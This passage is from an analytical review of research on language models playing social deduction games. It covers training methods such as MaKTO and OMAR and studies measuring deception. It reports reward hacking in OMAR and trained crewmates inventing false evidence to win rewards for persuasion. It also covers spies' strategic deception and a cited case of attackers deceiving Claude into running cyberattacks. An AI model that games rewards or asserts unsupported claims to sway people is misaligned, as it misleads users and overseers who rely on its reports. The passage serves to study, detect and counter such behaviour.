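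The next stage, which gives their system the name MaKTO, used a method called Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). DPO needs a better and a worse response to the same situation, but KTO needs only to know whether a response was acceptable. This is convenient in a real game, where a player speaks only once at any given moment. Ye and colleagues labelled the model's responses in three ways:

- Hand-written rules judged votes and night actions. A werewolf that attacked a player with a special role had acted acceptably, for example.
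- The vote judged speeches. If the group voted a player out, that player's speech was probably poor.
- GPT-4o checked whether speeches were consistent with the events of the game.

Judging speeches by votes is easier than tracking beliefs, but it can penalize honest speeches. If a werewolf persuades the village to vote out the real Seer, the Seer's truthful speech counts as unacceptable.

Still, training on these labels worked better than training on the final result. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, imitation alone gave an average win rate of 49.6% against a common set of opponents. Labelling individual responses raised it to 54.5%, while treating every response in a won game as acceptable and every response in a lost game as unacceptable lowered it to 45.8%. This fits the earlier failures of outcome-only training.

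The human records could not replace practice either. When Ye and colleagues took the labelled responses only from those records, the average win rate was 37.4%, well below that of imitation alone. The model also did worse when it practised only against copies of itself than when it played with varied models.

The full-size model won an average of 61% of its games in nine-player Werewolf, including its even score against itself. It won 65% of its 100 games against GPT-4o, but only 51% against a smaller model trained only by imitation. When the researchers replaced one role with one the model hadn't practised, its average was 56.3%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 56.0%.

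### Playing against people

Ye and colleagues then tested MaKTO with 14 people who had each played at least 1,000 games. In 20 games, the model controlled one whole side and people controlled the other. It won 12 of them, five of ten as villagers and seven of ten as werewolves. A side with an even chance of winning each game would win 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so the result shows that MaKTO could compete with these players but not that it was better. In 30 games with mixed teams, it won about 62%, while the people averaged 54%.

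The participants also had to say whether each of the other players was human or AI. They were right about MaKTO 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. The paper describes MaKTO's result as passing a specialised Turing test. A comparison with how often participants recognised one another as human would be more informative. If they did so 80% of the time, for example, MaKTO would still have seemed less human than the people did.

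Most of this resemblance came from imitating human records. People identified the model trained only by imitation 53.0% of the time, so the extra training changed the figure by about four points. On 51 held-out human games, that training left the model's score for identifying werewolves unchanged at 0.734, just below the human score of 0.742. It did make the model vote more accurately and abstain less often.

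### A human start, then self-play

Jiang and colleagues also used MaKTO's human games to teach Qwen3-4B what a sensible Werewolf discussion looks like. The model then played every role in each game, in a method they call OMAR. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they were voted out or killed early, and players on the losing side received 0.

If a player speaks five times, using 100 tokens each time, ordinary PPO has to pass credit for the win back through up to 500 steps, which makes the training signal noisy.

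OMAR assigns credit in two stages. First, it treats each speech as a single step. A part of the model called the critic predicts the final reward at each turn, and a speech gets credit if the prediction rises by the next turn. If the prediction goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the speech gets about 0.3, ignoring later turns and discounting. Second, OMAR treats this credit as a reward at the end of the speech and divides it among the speech's tokens, so no token is more than 100 steps from a reward.

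This makes the estimates steadier, but bad speeches on the winning side can still earn credit. Jiang and colleagues saw the model repeat the game's instructions and mix languages. They call this reward hacking, because the model can gain reward without doing what the researchers wanted.

To prevent this, GPT-5 checks whether each speech sounds natural, contains some reasoning, follows the required format and avoids common kinds of nonsense. A speech that fails gets a turn-level reward of zero, even if the speaker's side wins. The researchers also stop training if too many speeches fail or the model's word choices become increasingly random. Without the expert games and these safeguards, training easily failed. The paper's claim that social intelligence can emerge "without human supervision" needs qualification because people supplied the first examples and another company's model judged the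 language.

Training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. The paper does not specify which model played the villagers in these games, so it is hard to tell how strong the opposition was.

Jiang and colleagues also compared players who survived to the end with those who were eliminated. Surviving werewolves posed as villagers in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for eliminated werewolves. They present this as evidence that social intelligence helps players win, but a werewolf may also find it easier to pose as a villager when nobody suspects it.

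For example, suppose the Seer exposes half the werewolves. Exposed werewolves conceal their identity 20% of the time and survive 20% of the time. The others conceal it 70% of the time and survive 60% of the time. Even if concealment has no effect on survival within either group, 58% of the survivors will have concealed their identity, compared with 37% of those eliminated, a difference almost as large as the paper's. A better test would replay the same moment with and without the false claim. The paper's comparison also can't show that training increased concealment, because the survivors and the eliminated players used the same model.

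### What each approach gives up

| System | Training signal | Source of the words | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among three messages | Wins, votes and night actions | GPT-3.5, unchanged | Any message that GPT-3.5 didn't suggest |
| Choosing a tactic | Results of 120 recorded games | Gemini or GPT-4, unchanged | Any tactic outside a hand-made list of six |
| LSPO | Regret in a simplified game | Llama-3-8B, retrained on its own messages | Differences between messages in one group |
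| Cicero | Reinforcement learning for moves | A model trained on human messages | Independence from human games |
| MaKTO | Labels for individual responses | A model trained on expert games | Independence from human games |
| OMAR | Wins, with a filter on speeches | A model trained on expert games, then self-play | Independence from human games and direct control over the words |

Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates can write any short message and learn without data from human games, but training can push them to produce random tokens or stay silent. A language model avoids this risk if the reward never updates its weights, but then it can't learn to write better accusations.

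## False evidence, honest teamwork and what the games show

Imposters have to mislead other players to win, but the crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained often invented evidence too. They said whatever would convince enough players to vote out the true imposter, even though nobody had told them to lie and their side gains from the truth.

In one sample discussion, Yellow has found Purple's body in room (2, 0). Green says, "I don't know." After Red, the imposter, accuses Green, Green says that the body is in room (1, 0) and that "Player Red killed Player Blue". Both the room and the victim are wrong. Blue, who is alive, speaks next and says it believes Red is the imposter. Yellow agrees, and the group votes Red out.

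Blue is very unlikely to have believed a story in which it was murdered. It may have responded to the accusation and ignored the details, which would fit the finding that naming a player tends to attract votes. Blue and Yellow may also have suspected Red already.

### Why false evidence earns a reward

Neither the speaking reward nor the reward for winning depends on whether a message is true. A real sighting of Red and an invented one therefore earn the same speaking reward if they change beliefs equally.

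The listening loss is a partial safeguard against false evidence because it scores only the listener's conclusion. A crewmate who believes an invented sighting of the true imposter gets a lower loss, so training strengthens its trust in such reports. The loss penalises trust in false evidence only when the evidence points to an innocent player.

The speaking reward also encourages exaggeration. Suppose Pink's evidence leaves only Green and Blue as suspects, and Green is guilty in 60% of such games. Yellow starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. If Pink conveys the strength of its evidence accurately, Yellow's belief in Green rises to 0.6. Yellow's average belief in the true imposter is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so Pink's average reward is 0.02. If Pink instead claims to have seen Green commit the murder, and Yellow's belief in Green jumps to 0.95, the average belief is 0.6 × 0.95 +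 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Pink's average reward is then 0.09, more than four times as high, even though Yellow is overconfident and has a higher average listening loss.

The two signals conflict because the speaking reward rises in proportion to the probability, while the listening loss uses its logarithm. A speaking reward based on the logarithm would remove this reason to exaggerate, because Pink would do best by leaving Yellow's probability at 0.6. But an invented story that left it at 0.6 would still get as much reward as an honest account.

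Exaggeration can hurt the crew later. If half of all reported sightings are real, and the other half are guesses that are right 60% of the time, a reported sighting is right 80% of the time. Listeners who learn this will be only 80% sure of an accusation, even when the witness really saw the murder. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, senders lose credibility because they want something different from the receiver. Crewmates could lose credibility even though they want the same thing, because exaggerating harms later witnesses rather than the player who does it. Sarkar and colleagues don't report how many sightings were false or how far listeners discounted them.

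### Forgetting, lying or not caring

Sarkar and colleagues leave open two explanations for the unsupported claims. Small models may be unable to recall precisely what they saw, or such claims may be a fundamental feature of models of any size. The researchers don't say what would make the feature fundamental, but the reward is an obvious candidate.

Green's story looks more like confusion than deliberate deception, since a careful liar would probably not choose a victim who was about to speak. The model may also have remembered poorly, because it keeps only a fixed-size summary of a very long game. But forgetting alone should produce false sightings of innocent and guilty players alike, so it can't fully explain the false sightings if they mostly name the player the speaker already suspects.

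A crewmate that makes a false statement may also be neither forgetting nor lying. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that the speaker thinks is false. Its classification of Avalon dialogue separates deliberate lies, honest mistakes and speech that is careless about the truth. Crewmates may have learned this careless kind of speech, because their reward depends on a message's effect, regardless of its accuracy.

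The game's program could help separate these explanations because it has access to what every player has seen. It could check each factual claim in a message against the speaker's observations. It could also pause before the message, as it does for belief queries, and privately prompt the speaker to say where it last saw Red. If a crewmate answers correctly in private and then says something else in public, it hasn't forgotten. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, poor recall is more likely.

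Researchers could test whether the speaking reward or poor recall causes the false claims by training the same model with different weights on the reward, including zero, and counting the false claims. They could then repeat the test with a larger model, or with a transformer that can look back at the original observations. Better memory should make false claims rarer at every weight if poor recall is responsible. If the speaking reward is responsible, false claims should become more common as its weight rises, even in models that remember well. Even a weight of zero would leave some incentive to make false claims, because a convincing story also helps a crewmate win.

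### What untrained players do

Models that have not trained on the game offer a rough baseline. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models in a text version of *Among Us*. They wanted to see deception develop as a model pursued a longer-term goal, whereas earlier studies had mostly checked whether a model made a false statement or took a single dishonest option.

A post about the project, also called *Among Us*, explains that the prompts give the rules and objectives but don't require the models to lie. It introduces Deception Elo, a rating of deceptive ability modelled on chess ratings, and suggests that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. The rating measures success in the game, so nobody has to decide which statements were lies.

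The project also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They were trained on factual questions with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and they still worked well on the game. If a probe responded to the crewmates' invented sightings as it does to instructed lies, forgetting would become a less likely explanation for those sightings.

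Crewmates in this sandbox behave differently from Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that includes statements from the sandbox, found that crewmates rarely lie, so all 1,616 of its examples of lying crewmates come from models that were also instructed to assert a specific falsehood. Another language model decides whether each public statement is a lie by comparing it with what the player knew.

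The reward may have taught the trained crewmates to invent evidence, but poor recall would explain this contrast equally well. The trained crewmates had 1.5 billion parameters and a compressed memory, while the untrained players had at least 27 billion parameters and received a written summary of the game.

Untrained imposters may not tell many outright lies either. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of *Among Us* between copies of Llama 3.2, with four to eight players. They sorted deceptive statements into three types:

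- **Falsification** means stating something the speaker knows to be false.
- **Concealment** means leaving out a relevant fact.
- **Equivocation** means using vague language that misleads but remains technically true, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

Equivocation accounted for 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification for 2.2% and concealment for 0.7%. The rest were missing or unclassifiable. None of the types predicted who won. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, but games with more ejections also have more meetings, so they have more talk of every kind.

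Gemini assigned the labels. On a sample of 50 statements, its labels matched human labels 86% of the time, while the two people who labeled them agreed with each other 73% of the time. The paper lists no label for an honest statement, and it reports types of deception for crewmates as well as imposters. If Gemini was limited to the listed labels, some statements labeled as equivocation may just be vague. About 98% of all statements were suggestions or requests, such as "Let's all check Electrical next", which are hard to call true or false.

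In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse when models played a three-dimensional version of the game in Minecraft. Falsification made up 36.9% of the imposters' deceptive acts, and equivocation only about 0.6%. These shares include nonverbal acts, such as pretending to do a task or stalking a victim, so they aren't directly comparable with Milkowski and Weninger's.

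The definitions differ too. Ahn and colleagues classify counter-accusations as falsification and hedged speech as concealment, whereas Milkowski and Weninger's definition of equivocation covers noncommittal language. In some of Ahn and colleagues' experiments, the imposters' prompts also supplied deception tactics with worked examples. The reported rate of lying among imposters therefore depends heavily on the researchers' definitions and prompts.

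### Asking the speaker, or counting wins

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had players label their own statements in 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. Each player privately marked each of its statements as honest or deceptive, and classified the deceptive ones as omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players then judged the same statements.

Under this definition, a false statement made in good faith is not a lie. This helps distinguish lying from forgetting, but it relies on the model giving an accurate account of what it is doing.

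The results are hard to interpret. According to the abstract, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but the detailed results list 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. Villagers, who have much less to hide, labelled 107 of their own 150 statements (71%) as deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions, so the label covers much more than lying.

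Listeners were only slightly better than chance at identifying the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive. When listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker had given it the same label 71% to 73% of the time, but speakers had labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) avoids classifying statements. Its game, Mini-Mafia, has four players and a fixed first night, when the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The mafioso, the detective and the remaining villager then talk for two rounds and vote. The detective knows the truth and the mafioso wants to hide it, so the vote depends mainly on whom the villager believes.

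Costa and Vicente predict the mafioso's chance of winning, p, from three numbers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's ability to deceive, d is the detective's ability to disclose what it knows, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference m − d. Costa and Vicente call v the villager's ability to detect deception, but a higher v also makes the villager more likely to follow the mafioso when the mafioso is the more convincing speaker. Raising v from 1 to 2 lowers the mafioso's chance of winning from 27% to 12% if m − d is −1, but raises it from 73% to 88% if m − d is +1.

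They estimated these numbers for ten models from 14,000 games. The formula's predictions for combinations of models left out of the estimation had 76.6% less squared error than always assuming an even chance. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with an accuracy of 85.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 50.6%, about the same as random voting.

As the detective, GPT-5 Mini disclosed its information in the first round in 99.8% of its games, but Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its own. A mafioso can therefore win without lying particularly well if an honest player says too little. The speaking reward in *Among Us* could teach a quiet witness to speak up, but it also rewards players who pretend to be witnesses.

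### Reputation over fifty games

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studies what happens when a player who lies in one game has to face the same group again. Copies of GPT-5.1 played Avalon repeatedly, learned everyone's role after each game and wrote notes about one another to use in later games.

In the longest series, the same five agents played 50 games and referred to past games 105 times in their discussions. Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" in the notes from the first 20 games, then compared the two agents with the best reputations and the two with the worst. In the remaining games, the pair with the best reputations took 150 places on approved mission teams, 46% more than the other pair's 103.

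All five agents used the same model, so none began with a more honest character than the others. The program assigned roles at random, and the agents wrote their notes after learning the roles. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when Bob had been loyal and never when Bob had been a spy. An agent could therefore earn a good reputation partly by drawing loyal roles more often, rather than by being more honest. The comparison also covers only four agents in one series, so it shows that reputation and invitations were correlated, but not that one caused the other.

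Memory may still have helped the loyal side. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, in groups of five to ten players. Going by the reported percentages, the spies won 40 games with memory and 48 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but we would expect a difference in this direction if remembering past behaviour made deception harder.

Spies can also exploit the group's trust by letting early missions succeed, gaining a place on later teams and then sabotaging one, a common strategy among human players. Spies did this in nine of 12 games when the model used medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 low-effort games from the other series. Ellawela concludes that more reasoning supports more strategic deception. However, the prompts told the spies to deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy, so the experiment shows how well the model followed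 an instruction to deceive but does not show whether it would choose to deceive without one.

### Teamwork helps liars too

Spies benefit from the same cooperative skills as loyal players. They can agree on a target, support one another's claims and remember what each has said. They usually know their teammates, so they can cooperate from the start.

Ahn and colleagues list several deceptions that need more than one player, including mutual reinforcement, a manufactured coalition of witnesses and the planned sacrifice of a teammate. Agreement between liars can be very persuasive if listeners think the liars are acting independently. Suppose a crewmate thinks each of two witnesses has a 30% chance of lying. The chance that both are lying is 9% if they lie independently, but 30% if they are partners who only lie together.

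Better teamwork therefore doesn't imply more honesty. The kind of rewards Zhang and colleagues used to train the villagers could also train a deceiving side. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a player on the werewolf side for steering votes towards an innocent player, and that side's win rate rose with all five models they tested.

### Would a deployed agent learn the same thing?

The best reason to expect similar behaviour outside games is that a reward for influence reinforces whatever persuades people, true or false. An agent trained to close sales or win approval could face much the same incentive as a crewmate trained to change votes. Sarkar and colleagues consider their crewmates' behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game.

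One objection is that these games permit lying. Werewolf players expect each other to bluff, and a language model may have learned this from descriptions of the game. A model that bluffs in Werewolf could still give honest medical advice. Sarkar and colleagues report no test of whether their crewmates became less truthful outside the game, so their experiment doesn't show whether training had that effect.

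The games also assign players to opposing sides. An imposter has to lie to win, but many deployed agents have no comparable reason to mislead the people they work with. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about deployed agents from imposters and spies, but it is weaker for the crewmates, because they gave false evidence to players who shared their goal.

Another difference is that the trainer knows the truth in *Among Us*, while in a business negotiation or a political argument, a trainer may be able to measure only whether the listener agreed. The game is therefore the easier case. Even there, rewarding correct conclusions didn't keep the crewmates' evidence true, and rewarding agreement alone wouldn't even favour correct conclusions.

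The experiments are therefore a reason to test deployed agents for unsupported claims when their training rewards persuasion. They don't show how often agents would make such claims, or whether a much larger model would make them. Saad and colleagues cite a case of deception outside games in which attackers told Claude it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and Claude then carried out their attacks. That case shows that a deployed agent can be deceived, but not that rewards for influence teach agents to deceive.

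### Rewarding honest influence

Sarkar and colleagues call training for truthfulness an important direction for future work, and Zhang and colleagues propose constraining influence by truthfulness and consent. In *Among Us*, a truth term could take this form:

r = (Bₜ − Bₜ′) − μF

F is the number of factual claims in the message that the speaker's own observations don't support, and μ is the penalty for each. In the example where Pink pretended to have seen the murder, exaggerating raised its average reward by 0.07 per listener. With two listeners, a penalty above 0.14 would make honesty the better choice.

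The program would have to check claims against what the speaker saw, not just against what happened. Otherwise, Pink could claim to have seen Green kill Red, be right by luck and avoid the penalty. If the penalty worked, listeners would have more reason to trust real witnesses, although imposters could still invent sightings.

Checking would also require extracting the factual claims from free conversation. A language model could do this, much as GPT-4o checked speeches against the events of the game in Ye and colleagues' Werewolf system. But the speaker might learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, or to stop inventing sightings and say only that Green has been acting strangely, which the program can't check. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training has similarly discouraged language models from telling explicit lies but left room for vague or misleading statements.

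Another option is to train models to better judge what other players say. Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Avalon dialogue in which language models followed assigned tactics, together with written reasoning about whom to suspect. On 25 new games, their best detector outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5. Those games came from the same kind of generated dialogue as the training data, so the results on 20 games between people are more informative. In the games between people, every trained detector did better than the untrained model.

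Consent is harder to build into a reward. People who play Werewolf accept that others will try to deceive them, but someone who asks an agent for advice usually hasn't agreed to this. A designer can use the program's records to check whether Pink saw Green near the body, but not whether a listener understood that Pink would earn a reward for changing the listener's mind.
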